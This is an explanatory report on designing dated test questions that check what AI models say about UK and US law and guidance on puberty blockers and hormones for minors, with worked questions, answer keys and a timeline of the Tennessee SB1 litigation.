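# Dated test sets for checking what AI models say about youth gender medicine law and guidance

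## What a dated test question is and why this subject needs one

A dated test set is a collection of questions for checking whether an AI model knows rules that change over time. Each question names a place and a date, and each answer is recorded with the dates between which it was correct. The rules on puberty blockers and hormones for people under 18 suit this kind of test because legislatures, ministers, courts and health services in several countries changed them repeatedly between 2023 and 2026. A model can therefore give an answer that was correct a year earlier, or that is correct elsewhere, and the person who asked can't tell from the wording that it is wrong for their place and date.

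Nobody could fairly grade an answer to "how many US states have blanket bans?" without a date and a counting rule. Human Rights Watch's *They're Ruining People's Lives* (2025) put the number at 25 as of March 2025, and Campaign for Southern Equality's *Attacks on Gender Affirming Care* (2025) put it at 27 that September. Both organisations campaign against the bans. Two more states may have acted in the months between, or the two groups may count different laws as bans.

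There is some reason to think that people take such questions to chatbots. Deb, Fradley and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Evaluation of Information About Cardiovascular Implications of Gender-Affirming Care* that restrictive laws in several US states might push patients towards chatbots for advice. This seems a reasonable guess, but it is not a measurement of what patients do.

### The treatments and the rules about them

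Gender dysphoria is the distress a person may feel when their gender identity does not match the sex they were assigned at birth. Being transgender is not a diagnosis. *The Evolving Role of Pharmacists in Transgender Health Care* explains that the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, centres the diagnosis of gender dysphoria on clinically significant distress. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, uses a related term, gender incongruence, for a marked and persistent mismatch between experienced and assigned gender. ICD-11 lists gender incongruence under conditions related to sexual health rather than mental disorders, according to the *Kiel Gender Dysphoria Questionnaire (KGDQ)*. Legal texts may use both terms, so a question writer needs to know both.

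Puberty blockers, or gonadotrophin-releasing hormone (GnRH) analogues, are drugs that suppress the hormones of puberty. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024), which accompanied new British restrictions, lists their licensed uses as abnormally early puberty and some growth disorders in children, and prostate and breast cancer in adults. Doctors who prescribe them for gender dysphoria do so off-label, meaning outside the licensed uses. Cross-sex hormones are testosterone or oestrogen, given to bring on physical features of the sex the patient identifies with. The two treatments are different, so a rule about one does not necessarily cover the other.

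"Is it allowed?" can also mean several things. A law makes an act legal or illegal for everyone it covers. A health service's funding policy determines what that service will provide or pay for, but does not apply to private clinics. A clinical guideline is a professional body's advice on good treatment. County Health Rankings' *Gender-affirming care for youth* names the World Professional Association for Transgender Health and the Endocrine Society as two bodies whose guidance describes the standard of care. The question can also be about what clinics actually offer.

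The law on a treatment can differ from the care patients can get. In the last days of May 2024, according to the Department of Health and Social Care, Britain had no legal restriction specific to GnRH analogues, but the health services in England and Scotland had already paused new prescriptions of them to under-18s for gender dysphoria. Calling the drugs "banned" would have misstated the law, though it would have come close to describing what a family could get from the NHS. Massachusetts passed laws to protect access to gender-affirming care, but some of its hospitals stopped providing it to minors in the face of threats from the Trump administration, as KFF Health News' *Even in Blue States, Hospitals Have Continued To Drop Gender-Affirming Care* reports. A test question therefore has to make clear whether it is about the law or the care available.

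### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model learns from text gathered by its developer, and its training cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. The cutoff is usually imprecise, because people keep writing about an event for years and the last months before the cutoff tend to be thinly covered.

In a closed-book test, the model answers from its training, without search or documents. Its answers cannot reflect rule changes made after its training cutoff, and it may give the old rule without hedging.

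Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a fixed collection, for the model to read before it answers. It can supply information about recent events that the model lacks. It can also lead to wrong answers when an older version of a rule governs the question but the search returns the newest. Some systems therefore filter documents by date, as *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) did for German statutes.

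### The record behind one question

A parent or a journalist might ask whether a private UK clinic could start a 15-year-old on puberty blockers on 15 July 2024. The UK government's *Medicines (Gonadotrophin-Releasing Hormone Analogues) (Emergency Prohibition) (England, Wales and Scotland) Order 2024*, in force from 3 June 2024, governs this. The short answer is no, but the question needs revising before anyone can use it in a test.

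"UK" is too broad. The order did not apply to Northern Ireland, which came under the ban only on 27 August 2024, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Legislation restricting the sale and supply of gonadotrophin-releasing hormone analogues extended* (2024). The question therefore had no single answer for the whole United Kingdom on 15 July. "Start" is imprecise because the order prohibits selling or supplying the drug but not writing a private prescription. The question also omits the purpose, which matters because the order still allowed a private prescription for early puberty, for example. The table gives a more precise version, with the fields that every question in the set would need.

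| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | On 15 July 2024, could a pharmacy in England lawfully supply a puberty blocker for gender dysphoria to a 15-year-old who had never had one, on a new prescription from a UK private clinic? |
| Jurisdiction | England (same answer in Wales and Scotland, not in Northern Ireland) |
| As-of date (the date the question is about) | 15 July 2024 |
| Run date (the day the model gets the question) | The tester enters it at each run, for example 10 December 2026 |
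| Treatment | GnRH analogue, to suppress puberty in gender dysphoria or gender incongruence |
| Patient's age | 15 on the day of the prescription |
| New or existing patient | New: no course begun before 3 June 2024 and no prescription in the six months before that day |
| Public or private provider | Private, with a UK-registered prescriber |
| Answer key (the recorded correct answer) | No |
| Validity period (the span over which the key is true) | From 3 June 2024; no end date recorded |
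| Source | UK government's emergency order, articles 3 and 6 |
| Key last checked | December 2026, against the text of the order |

Each answer has its own validity period, which can extend past the expiry of the document it was based on. The emergency order was due to lapse at the end of 2 September 2024, but ministers extended it. Colquhoun (2024) reported in *GnRH ban extended indefinitely* that an order without an expiry date would follow on 1 January 2025, with a review in 2027. The answer therefore remained "no" from one order to the next. Nothing after July 2024 matters much for the question in the table, but for a question about a later date, somebody has to check whether the rule has changed since.

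Changing one field in the question can change the answer. If the patient had received a prescription in March 2024, the order would treat them as having already started, so supply could continue if a UK-registered prescriber wrote the new prescription and it met the formalities. If the date were 31 May 2024, the answer would be yes, because ministers had signed the order two days earlier but it was not yet in force, meaning legally operative. The provider also matters, because new rules for general practitioners in the English NHS took effect on 26 June, more than three weeks after the rules on private prescriptions. On 15 June, the law barred supply to a new private patient but not yet to the same patient at an NHS surgery, although NHS policy was against it.

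The source field is also needed because official documents can contain errors. The Department of Health and Social Care's memorandum, published alongside the order it explains, gives the order's expiry as 2 September 2024 in one paragraph and 2 September 2004 in another. The second date is obviously a slip, and the order itself has the right year, but an answer key copied from the wrong paragraph would mark correct answers wrong. Secondary sources are still useful for finding out that something has changed. For the United States, KFF's *LGBTQ Health Policy* page links to a tracker of state restrictions, penalties and court challenges. Question writers can use such a tracker to find the relevant statute or court order, which should then be the source for the answer key.

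### A stated date, or "now"

The question in the table includes a date, so its answer key is fixed. A tester can ask a model the question in 2026 or 2030 and the right answer will still be no, unless someone finds an error in the key or a later ruling retroactively changes the law as of that date.

A question without a date, such as "can a private clinic in England start a 15-year-old on puberty blockers?", is about the day on which someone asks it. The law allowed a clinic to do this on 15 May 2024 but not two months later. The test set can still include such a question, but it needs a list of successive answers, each with a first and last day, instead of a single answer key. The correct answer is the one whose validity period contains the date *d*. This is the as-of date for a question with a stated date and the run date for a question about "now".

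Keeping the whole list also lets a grader tell outdated answers from answers that were never true. Suppose a model replies to the July question that no law prevented the clinic from starting treatment. That reply is outdated, because it matches the entry that ended on 2 June 2024. A reply that Britain had outlawed these drugs for every child, whatever the illness, matches no entry on the list, so it was never true. A grader with only the current key would mark both replies wrong without learning why. The remedies probably differ, because newer documents may correct an outdated answer but do little for one that was never true.

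Stated dates also make it easier to compare models fairly. If a tester runs one model in May and another in July, a question about "now" refers to a different date for each. A closed-book model may also have no access to the current date. Questions about "now" are still worth asking because most people ask that way, but a wrong answer could come from an error about the rule, the date, or both.

### What happens when nobody updates the key

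General-knowledge tests give some measure of how fast answer keys go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of questions with recorded answers. In its opening example, one of the five, SelfAware (2023), still lists China as the country with the most people, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

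The researchers first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. They then looked up current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, trying Wikipedia first and, if that failed, breaking the question into parts for repeated Google searches. They put the questions to eight models, released between July 2023 and late 2024, and had a model judge whether any two answers stated the same fact. In hand checks, the question sorting was 90% accurate, the looked-up answers 89.52% and the judging 97%.

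For each of the *N* time-sensitive questions in a benchmark, let *k* be the recorded key, *w* the answer from the web and *m* the model's answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The three measures are then:

Dataset drift score = (1/N) Σ 1[k ≠ w]

Evaluation misleading rate = (1/N) Σ 1[m = w and m ≠ k]

Temporal alignment gap = (1/N) Σ (1[m = w] − 1[m = k])

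The drift score is the share of a benchmark's answer keys that are out of date, so it doesn't depend on which model is tested. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong. The gap is how often a model agrees with current facts minus how often it agrees with the old key, so it is positive when the model agrees with current facts more often. The table shows the published figures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from July 2024 as the example model, with gaps calculated from its published agreement rates.

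| Benchmark (year) | Time-sensitive share of questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, GPT-4o-mini | Alignment gap, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | +7.6 points |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | +4.4 points |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | +13.0 points |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | +15.6 points |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | +14.9 points |

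Across all eight models the misleading rate ran from about 8% to 24%, and 70% of the gaps were positive.

Two of the drift scores look wrong. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the web on 77.78% of the questions, including 17.11% where it contradicted the key. The model, the web and the key all agreed on the remaining 60.67%, so at most about 39% of the keys can have expired, and the published 63.8% is impossible if the judging was consistent. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini matched either the web or the key, but not both, on about 35% of the questions. The web and the key differ in each of those cases, so the true drift should be at least that high, well above the published 24.2%. Both doubtful scores are identical to figures that Jiang and colleagues report elsewhere for how often Qwen2.5-14B agreed with the web, so a copying error seems likely. A drift of about a third is a fairer reading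 than the published range of 24% to 64%, and even that is probably a little high, since roughly one in ten of the looked-up answers was wrong.

A third of the time-sensitive questions is a small part of TriviaQA, because only one question in 45 is time-sensitive. In a test set on youth gender medicine, nearly every question would be time-sensitive, apart from those included because their answers don't change. A problem that has little effect on scores in general benchmarks would therefore affect most of the score here.

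Another experiment is relevant to retrieval, because BoolQ supplies a short passage with each question. GPT-4o-mini's gap was +4.44 points without the passage and −14.89 points with it. Some of that change is unsurprising, because the BoolQ answer keys are based on the passages. Still, giving the model an old document moved it back towards the old answer, and an out-of-date legal summary could presumably do the same.

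These measures compare an answer key with current law and guidance but do not record the versions in between, so they cannot distinguish a model that is two years out of date from one that has made something up.

### What already exists

Dated questions already exist for other areas of law. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on Chinese law, includes 452 questions of the form "which version of this statute was in force on this date?". Gemini-3-Flash with reasoning on scored highest, at 60.62%. In a companion task, which gave the model a version and a date and asked only whether that version was in force, it scored 92.92% with reasoning and 64.17% without. The yes-or-no form is evidently much easier, and guessing would get about half of a balanced set right, so a test on gender medicine that relied on it would overstate what the models know. Asking for the rule as well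 as the yes-or-no answer would be safer.

Nobody appears to have published a dated test set for youth gender medicine itself. Eight English-language queries on 5 December 2026, across a preprint server, PubMed, the web and news, found none. This doesn't prove that none exists, because web indexes lag by months, the queries would not have found work in other languages, and AI companies may have unpublished in-house tests.

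The existing work closest to a dated test set measures other things. The Daneshjou Lab's *Anti-LGBTQIA+ Medical Bias in LLMs* dataset contains reviewers' ratings of 152 replies, from four models and 38 prompts, for inappropriate content and clinical usefulness. Deb and colleagues looked at information on heart risks. Most recently, *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026), an investigation for the British newsletter QueerAF, reports on 168 questions put to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Of the 504 replies, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term, including replies to questions about other subjects. This is a finding about framing. Chloe Turner, the researcher on the project, acknowledged that a reply might be "accurate in a narrow sense, citing real reports and real rulings", and still treat trans people's lives as a matter for clinical and legal authority. A dated test set would check only whether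 replies are accurate in that narrow sense, and nobody seems to have published such a check for these three models on this subject.

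## The United Kingdom's restrictions on puberty blockers, 2024 to 2026

The example question about a pharmacy in England depended on one emergency order. By the end of 2024, Britain had several other restrictions on puberty blockers, issued by different bodies and applying to different providers. NHS England decides what NHS clinics in England offer. Ministers control private supply through orders under the Medicines Act 1968, and separate regulations limit what general practitioners (GPs) may prescribe under their NHS contracts.

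### The sequence of changes

NHS England acted first, publishing its policy against routine use of puberty blockers for gender dysphoria in under-18s on 12 March 2024. That date comes from its later guidance for prescribers, *Government restrictions on use of puberty suppressing hormones (puberty blockers)* (2024). SEGM's *NHS England Stops Prescribing Puberty Blockers and Updates its Cross-Sex Hormones Policy* gives 1 April as the day the policy took effect. SEGM is a group sceptical of these treatments for minors, so an answer key should take the effective date from the policy itself.

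Under an exception in the guidance, patients whom the NHS had referred to a children's hormone team by 31 March 2024 could still start treatment despite the stop. The exception may have made no difference to anyone. *No new puberty blocker prescriptions for trans youth in over a year* (PinkNews, 2025) reported that officials said NHS England had issued no new prescriptions for blockers or hormones to trans under-18s in at least a year. The questions "Did the policy allow any new patients?" and "Did any new patients get the drug?" therefore seem to have different answers.

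That policy did not cover private clinics. Victoria Atkins, the Conservative health secretary, closed most of the private route with the emergency order of 29 May. Her Labour successor, Wes Streeting, kept the ban after the July election, extended it twice, and then replaced it with an order with no expiry date. The dates of the emergency orders below come from the UK Government's *Government's response to the targeted consultation on proposed changes*, and those of the indefinite order come from its *Ban on puberty blockers to be made indefinite on experts' advice*.

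| Measure | Announced or made | In effect | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England policy | 12 March 2024 | From 1 April 2024 | England |
| First emergency order | 29 May 2024 | 3 June to 2 September 2024 | England, Wales, Scotland |
| GP contract regulations | 29 May 2024 | From 26 June 2024 | England |
| Welsh GP contract regulations | 27 June 2024 | From 19 July 2024 | Wales |
| Second emergency order | August 2024 | 27 August (Northern Ireland) or 3 September (elsewhere) to 26 November 2024 | Whole UK |
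| Third emergency order | By 8 November 2024 | 27 November to 31 December 2024 | Whole UK |
| Indefinite order | 11 December 2024 | From 1 January 2025 | Whole UK |

Under all four orders on private supply, the correct answer to whether a new private patient in Leeds could get puberty blockers has been no. Over the same period, the question of which order was in force has had four correct answers, and the question of whether the ban had an expiry date has had two.

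Press accounts of these restrictions contain small errors that matter for dated questions. JURIST's *UK announces indefinite ban on puberty blockers for children under 18* says ministers extended the emergency ban three times. There were three emergency orders but only two extensions, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Ban on puberty blockers in the UK made indefinite, government says* reports. On 15 July 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *Labour minister backs Tory puberty-blockers ban* said that Streeting had "permanently banned" the drugs. He was defending an order due to expire seven weeks later, and the order without an expiry date was still almost six months away.

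"Permanent" is less precise than "indefinite", but a grader should probably accept it for dates after 1 January 2025, since NHS England's guidance uses it. The claim that "the ban expires in 2027" has never been true. A review is due that year, and official papers give more than one date for it. The Commission on Human Medicines, which advises ministers on drug safety, recommended a review in April 2027. Ministers promised to publish a report in October. According to RPC's *Medicines (Gonadotrophin-Releasing Hormone Analogues) (Restrictions on Private Sales and Supplies) Order 2024* (2025), an opinion from the committee that checks the government's impact assessments, the legislation requires a review by 1 October 2027. A test question about the month should specify whether it means the advice or the legal duty.

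### The High Court ruling of July 2024

The trans advocacy group TransActual and an anonymous young person challenged the first emergency order in the High Court, which dismissed the case on 29 July 2024. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the claimants made three arguments. The first was that ministers had no evidence of a danger serious and immediate enough to justify skipping the usual consultation. The second was that, because ministers had consulted others, they should also have consulted groups such as TransActual, even in an emergency. The third was that the failure to consult breached the young person's right to respect for private life.

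On the first ground, the court gave ministers wide discretion and accepted the Cass Review, the inquiry NHS England had commissioned, as strong enough evidence of potential risk. On the second ground, it found that ministers' talks with other bodies were an exchange of views and did not create a duty to consult more widely. On the third, it accepted that the case engaged the young person's right but held that ministers had acted within their discretion. TransActual said it could not afford to appeal.

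The ruling is an unusual entry for a test set because it did not change the correct answer to any question about supply. The order was in force on both 28 July and 30 July. The ruling did change the correct answers to questions about the litigation. A likely error is to say that the court found puberty blockers unsafe. That would misstate the decision, because the case was a judicial review, which examines how ministers reached a decision.

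### Four nations

The first emergency order in the private ban did not cover Northern Ireland, although its health minister, Mike Nesbitt, signed the order alongside Atkins because the Medicines Act requires both ministers to act jointly. The ban was extended to Northern Ireland in August, after the Northern Ireland Executive, the devolved government, agreed to it, as Community Pharmacy England noted at the time. The Executive agreed again before the indefinite order, according to Nesbitt (2024) in *The Introduction of a UK-wide Indefinite Order*. Anyone who took Nesbitt's signature as proof of coverage would date the Northern Irish ban twelve weeks too early.

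NHS practice also varies across the UK. The Law Society of Ireland reported that Scotland's youth gender clinic announced a pause on new prescriptions in April 2024. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Puberty blockers* reports that Wales stopped in the months after England, and that Northern Ireland had not prescribed the drugs to under-18s since 2020. These are journalists' summaries and give no exact days, so a question writer can use them to decide where to look but not to set a validity period.

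The rules for GPs are better documented. The UK Government's (2024) regulations for England restricted GP prescribing from 26 June. Welsh Government's *The National Health Service (General Medical Services Contracts) (Prescription of Drugs Etc.)* (2024) took effect in Wales on 19 July. For just over three weeks, the contract rules stopped GPs in England, but not in Wales, from starting new patients on blockers for gender dysphoria. Mishcon de Reya's summary describes the English regulations as a limit on prescribing "by the NHS", which omits that they apply only in England and only to GPs.

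### Who is exempt

The cut-off for counting as an existing private patient is 3 June 2024 in Great Britain and 27 August 2024 in Northern Ireland. A teenager who began private treatment in Belfast on 1 July 2024 therefore counts as an existing patient there, but a pharmacy in Leeds could not lawfully have supplied the first dose that day.

Official summaries describe this exemption less accurately than the order does. Under article 6, a person is exempt if they started a course "on any occasion" before 3 June. The clause about prescriptions from the previous six months adds people to the exempt group, including some who never took the drug. The list of exceptions in NHS England's guidance instead allows a repeat prescription only if the initial one dates from those six months. *Introduction of a UK-wide Indefinite Order* (McBride, 2024), the chief medical officer's letter to Northern Irish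 prescribers, has the same wording with the later date. Read literally, this wording would exclude a patient who had been on the drug since January 2023, whom the order plainly protects. NHS England's guidance says elsewhere that existing patients of UK prescribers can continue, so this looks like poor drafting, but an answer key based on the list alone would be wrong.

Sources also disagree on which patients count as having already started treatment under the English GP rules. NHS England includes those who received a prescription since 3 December 2023, the date also used in the Welsh regulations. The Department of Health and Social Care's memorandum puts the cutoff six months before the English regulations took effect, which gives 26 December 2023. A child whose only prescription was dated 10 December 2023 would therefore be an existing patient only under the earlier cutoff. Only the text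 of the English regulations can settle which date applies. Until someone has checked it, question writers should avoid questions about prescriptions issued between the two dates.

Under the exemption for other conditions, such as abnormally early puberty, a pharmacy can accept a child's new prescription from a UK private doctor but must refuse one from a doctor registered only in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. According to the memorandum, ministers barred all puberty blocker prescriptions from these doctors for under-18s because British pharmacists can't easily check what a foreign prescription is for.

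The ban also has an exception within gender medicine, because it covers only drugs given to suppress puberty. NHS England's guidance says that a UK private doctor may still prescribe a GnRH analogue to an under-18 alongside cross-sex hormones, for instance to lower testosterone when oestrogen alone does not lower it enough. The statement "No under-18 in Britain can start a GnRH analogue for gender dysphoria on a private prescription" is therefore false, although most readers of the news would think it true, so a test question on this point needs to include the words "to suppress puberty".

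The orders do not cover oestrogen or testosterone. In December 2024 the guidance stated that the legislation did not restrict prescriptions for them, including those from EEA doctors, while NHS policy allowed them only from age 16 and only the NHS children's gender service would start them. Questions about hormones with an as-of date after December 2024 should stay out of the set until someone has checked NHS England's current policy and the outcome of any consultation on changing it.

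### The PATHWAYS trial

Research was supposed to be the main exception to the NHS stop. PATHWAYS, run by King's College London, is a trial of puberty blockers in young people with gender incongruence. The first emergency order allowed such a study, because its definition of "supply" excludes supply for an authorised clinical trial. In December 2024 the government hoped the first patients would join by spring 2025.

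The NHS puberty blocker trial paused in February 2026 after the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) raised concerns and advised a minimum age of 14 instead of 10, according to Evangelicals Now's *Puberty-blockers age plan blasted* (2026). The organisers later settled on 11. In June, Wetherill (2026) reported a planned start date of 1 August in *NHS Trial Sets New Age Limits for Puberty Blockers with Safeguards*.

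Opponents then asked the High Court for permission to bring a judicial review, but Mr Justice Chamberlain refused. OUTinPerth's *UK High Court clears the way for puberty blocker trial to proceed* reported that the university would begin recruiting 220 children aged 11 to 16. MacLachlan, who opposes the trial, puts the number at 226 in *Responsible Adults Protect Children From Harm* and gives 1 August as the start of recruitment. Nesbitt suspended Northern Ireland's participation in February, and after the ruling his party said it would oppose joining, according to Christian Today's *Ulster Unionists to prevent use of puberty blockers on children*.

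The best-supported account is that the trial had clearance to recruit from August 2026, with Northern Ireland excluded. It is less certain whether any child has yet received the drug, and all of this rests on press and campaign reports. GMJ News' *UK Regulator Pauses PATHWAYS Trial Amid Safety Review* (2026) is dated 12 October 2026, which would suggest a second pause, but its page data show that it was last modified on 13 September, a month before that date. Its headline also describes the subject as a treatment for a rare disease. The article is poor evidence of a new pause, but it is a reason to check with the MHRA before writing any answer key for autumn 2026.

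It is safer to ask whether the PATHWAYS trial was open to new participants on 1 March 2026. The answer is no, because the trial was paused at the time. If recruitment did open in August, that changed the answer to a question about NHS research but not the answer to one about a new private patient.

### Eight questions and their keys

The questions below form pairs that differ in one field. The table shortens some questions to just the change, but the real test set would write them out in full so that the model never needs to see the other question in the pair. All the questions assume that the prescription meets the formal requirements, such as showing the patient's age.

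| No. | Question | Key | Validity period | Source to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On 1 August 2024, could a pharmacy in Glasgow lawfully supply a puberty blocker, to suppress puberty in gender dysphoria, to a 15-year-old who had never had one, on a UK doctor's private prescription written that day? | No | From 3 June 2024; no end date recorded | First emergency order, articles 3 and 6 |
| 2 | As 1, but in Belfast | Yes | Until 26 August 2024 | First emergency order, article 1 |
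| 3 | As 2, but on 1 September 2024 | No | From 27 August 2024; no end date recorded | Second emergency order |
| 4 | As 3, but the patient had begun treatment on 1 July 2024 | Yes | No change recorded | Second emergency order |
| 5 | On 1 July 2024, did the GP contract regulations bar a GP in Bristol from starting a 15-year-old on a puberty blocker for gender dysphoria, outside a clinical trial? | Yes | From 26 June 2024; no end date recorded | English GP regulations |
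| 6 | As 5, but a GP in Cardiff | No | Until 18 July 2024 | Welsh GP regulations |
| 7 | On 1 March 2025, could a pharmacy in Leeds lawfully supply a GnRH analogue to an 8-year-old for abnormally early puberty, on a new private prescription from a UK doctor? | Yes | No change recorded | Indefinite order |
| 8 | As 7, but from a doctor registered only in France | No | From 3 June 2024; no end date recorded | Indefinite order |

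Questions 1 and 2 test whether a model accounts for the nation, 2 and 3 the date, 3 and 4 the patient's status, and 7 and 8 the prescriber. A model that has learned only that "the UK banned puberty blockers in 2024" and answers no to every question about supply would get questions 1, 3 and 8 right. It would get 2, 4 and 7 wrong, and those errors are more informative than a total score.

A model can get Question 2 wrong in two ways, and a yes-or-no reply doesn't show which. It may treat the June order as covering the whole United Kingdom, or it may apply the August extension too soon. The second error is recency bias, which means using the newest version of a rule when an older one governs. If the model must also give the date the rule took effect, a reply of "3 June" suggests the first error and "27 August" the second.

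Question 7 is a control item, because its answer did not change over the period. A model that gets it wrong has applied the ban to a use it never covered.

### Pages with misleading dates

A key writer or a search tool can also take the wrong date from an otherwise sound page. Colquhoun (2024) says in a November 2024 news item, *GnRH restrictions extended again*, that a consultation on these medicines took place in 2023. The consultation on making the private ban indefinite ran from 20 August to 8 October 2024. Colquhoun may have meant NHS England's consultation on its draft policy, which SEGM dates to August 2023. Either way, a model that read the item could easily give 2023 as the start of the NHS restriction, when NHS England had published only a draft. That draft would still have let some patients start puberty blockers in "exceptional circumstances", a provision the final policy dropped.

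The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's explainer has a different problem. Its web address is dated 17 July 2024, but the text describes the High Court as having dismissed TransActual's case "today". A note at the end explains that the Bureau updated the article on 29 July. Suppose a test asks whether the court had ruled by 20 July 2024. The correct answer is no, but a search tool that dates pages by their web address would let this one through a filter meant to exclude everything after 20 July, giving the model a page reporting the ruling.

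An official update stamp can mislead in the opposite direction. The government's consultation response is marked "Updated 9 October 2025" but still describes the third emergency order, which expired on 31 December 2024, as "currently in place". A model that relied on the stamp would wrongly report that the order was still in force in October 2025. Medical Brief's *NHS England bans puberty blockers at clinics* shows 24 October 2025 above a report of the March 2024 decision, probably because the site prints the date of the visit at the top of every page.

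The legislation can be misdated too. The first emergency order is statutory instrument number 727 of 2024, and its file name contains the string 20240727. At least one search index has treated that as 27 July 2024, nearly eight weeks after the order came into force. The same index lists the GP regulations, number 728, under 28 July. The correct dates appear a few lines below the order's title, so whoever writes the answer key should take them from there and record the page's publication and update dates separately.

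## Tennessee's ban and the Supreme Court ruling that left it in place

The best-known American case, *United States v. Skrmetti*, left Tennessee's ban on gender medicine for minors in force, much as the High Court case in London left the British supply rules unchanged. The Supreme Court's decision was one of five federal court rulings between June 2023 and June 2025 on whether Tennessee could enforce the ban, and only two of the others changed the answer. A doctor in Nashville could not lawfully start a 15-year-old on puberty blockers for gender dysphoria the day before the Supreme Court's decision or the day after.

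### What Senate Bill 1 prohibits

Tennessee's legislature passed Senate Bill 1 (SB1) on 23 February 2023. The governor approved it on 2 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023). The approval date on the Act itself is handwritten, and a machine-read copy garbles it.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1* (2023) sets an effective date of 1 July 2023. It bars healthcare providers from prescribing, administering or dispensing puberty blockers or hormones to anyone under 18, or performing surgery on them, if the purpose is to help the minor live as an identity "inconsistent with the minor's sex" or to treat distress about the mismatch. The same drugs remain lawful for precocious puberty, congenital defects, disease and injury. The ban covers telehealth appointments with a minor who is in Tennessee. The state attorney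 general can seek $25,000 per violation, licensing boards can discipline the provider, and the patient or a parent who did not consent can sue.

Patients already in treatment could continue until 31 March 2024 if the treating physician certified in writing that stopping would be harmful. The physician could not move them to a different procedure for the same purpose. The correct answer to whether these patients could still be treated changed on 1 April 2024, with no court ruling or legislative vote that day. A model that learned about SB1 mainly from news of the litigation could easily miss this change.

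The exemption applied only to treatment that began before 1 July 2023. The drug ban was blocked for the first week of July, so a patient could have started treatment on 3 July. Under the Act's wording, that patient would have had no winding-down period.

SB1 also deleted an older provision, section 63-1-169 of the Tennessee Code. Test writers need to check that section before they write the answer key for a question about care in Tennessee prior to July 2023, because "no rule existed" may be the wrong answer.

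### Ten days in the summer of 2023

Three transgender minors, their parents and a doctor sued before the law took effect. On 28 June, Judge Eli Richardson of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee partly granted their request for a preliminary injunction in *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023). A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops someone from doing something, here state officials from enforcing a law, while the case proceeds. Whether a court grants one depends largely on who seems likely to win.

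The order did not block private lawsuits under SB1 or the law's surgery ban. The families had not asked the judge to block the lawsuits. They had challenged the surgery ban, but he found that they lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring that claim. The surgery ban therefore took effect on 1 July 2023 as planned, and no later ruling in the case blocked it. The statement "A judge blocked Tennessee's law" is accurate only for the state's enforcement of the drug ban.

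Tennessee appealed within hours and asked for a stay, an order that suspends an injunction. Richardson denied the request on 30 June in his *Order Denying Motion for a Stay Pending Appeal* (2023). The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted the stay on 8 July, which let the state enforce the drug ban for the first time.

In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *L. W., et al. v. Skrmetti, et al* (2023), Chief Judge Sutton called the majority's views "initial", added "We may be wrong", and noted that the court had had one week to decide. He promised to speed up the appeal and aim for a decision by the end of September. The court reversed the injunction on 28 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. By then, the drug ban had been enforceable for almost twelve weeks.

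The July opinion also appears to contain a slip in Judge White's partial dissent. She wrote that she would narrow the injunction rather than stay it, but her closing paragraph says she would uphold "the stay" for the plaintiffs and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which would leave them without the protection she had just argued for. She almost certainly meant the injunction. A test question about her position should rely on the opinion as a whole.

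### Enacted, in force, blocked and upheld

A single "status" field cannot hold this history. On 5 July 2023, for instance, SB1 was enacted, its effective date had passed, a judge had blocked one part of it, and no court had upheld it. A test set needs a separate field for each of these, filled in for each provision. Whether a provision was in force on a date *d* then follows from two conditions:

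- its effective date was *d* or earlier; and
- no injunction that covered it was operating on *d*.

Neither condition includes the word "upheld." A law can be in force for years before any court upholds it, and most laws are never challenged.

| Date | Enacted | Effective date reached | Blocked | In force | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | No, passed but unsigned | No | Nothing | Nothing | No ruling |
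| 29 June 2023 | Yes | No | State enforcement of the drug ban | Nothing | No |
| 5 July 2023 | Yes | Yes | State enforcement of the drug ban | Surgery ban, right to sue | No |
| 15 July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Nothing, injunction stayed | Whole Act, with existing patients exempt | No, only an "initial" view |
| 1 April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Whole Act, exemption over | By the Sixth Circuit, 28 September 2023 |
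| 19 June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Whole Act, exemption over | By the Supreme Court, 18 June 2025 |

The row for 5 July shows why "was it lawful?" is a bad question for that week. The injunction restrained state officials but did not repeal the ban or remove the right to sue. A doctor who prescribed testosterone that day was temporarily protected from the attorney general, but perhaps not from a private lawsuit, which the Act allows until 30 years after the patient turns 18. It is also unclear whether the state could later have taken action over treatment given during the injunction. A test can instead ask "Could state officials enforce the ban on 5 July 2023?", to which the answer is clearly no.

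Questions should also avoid 28 June and 8 July themselves. Richardson's injunction took effect as soon as he issued it, so the right answer for either day could depend on the hour.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court heard argument on 4 December 2024 and ruled 6–3 for Tennessee on 18 June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Skrmetti*. The case concerned the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment.

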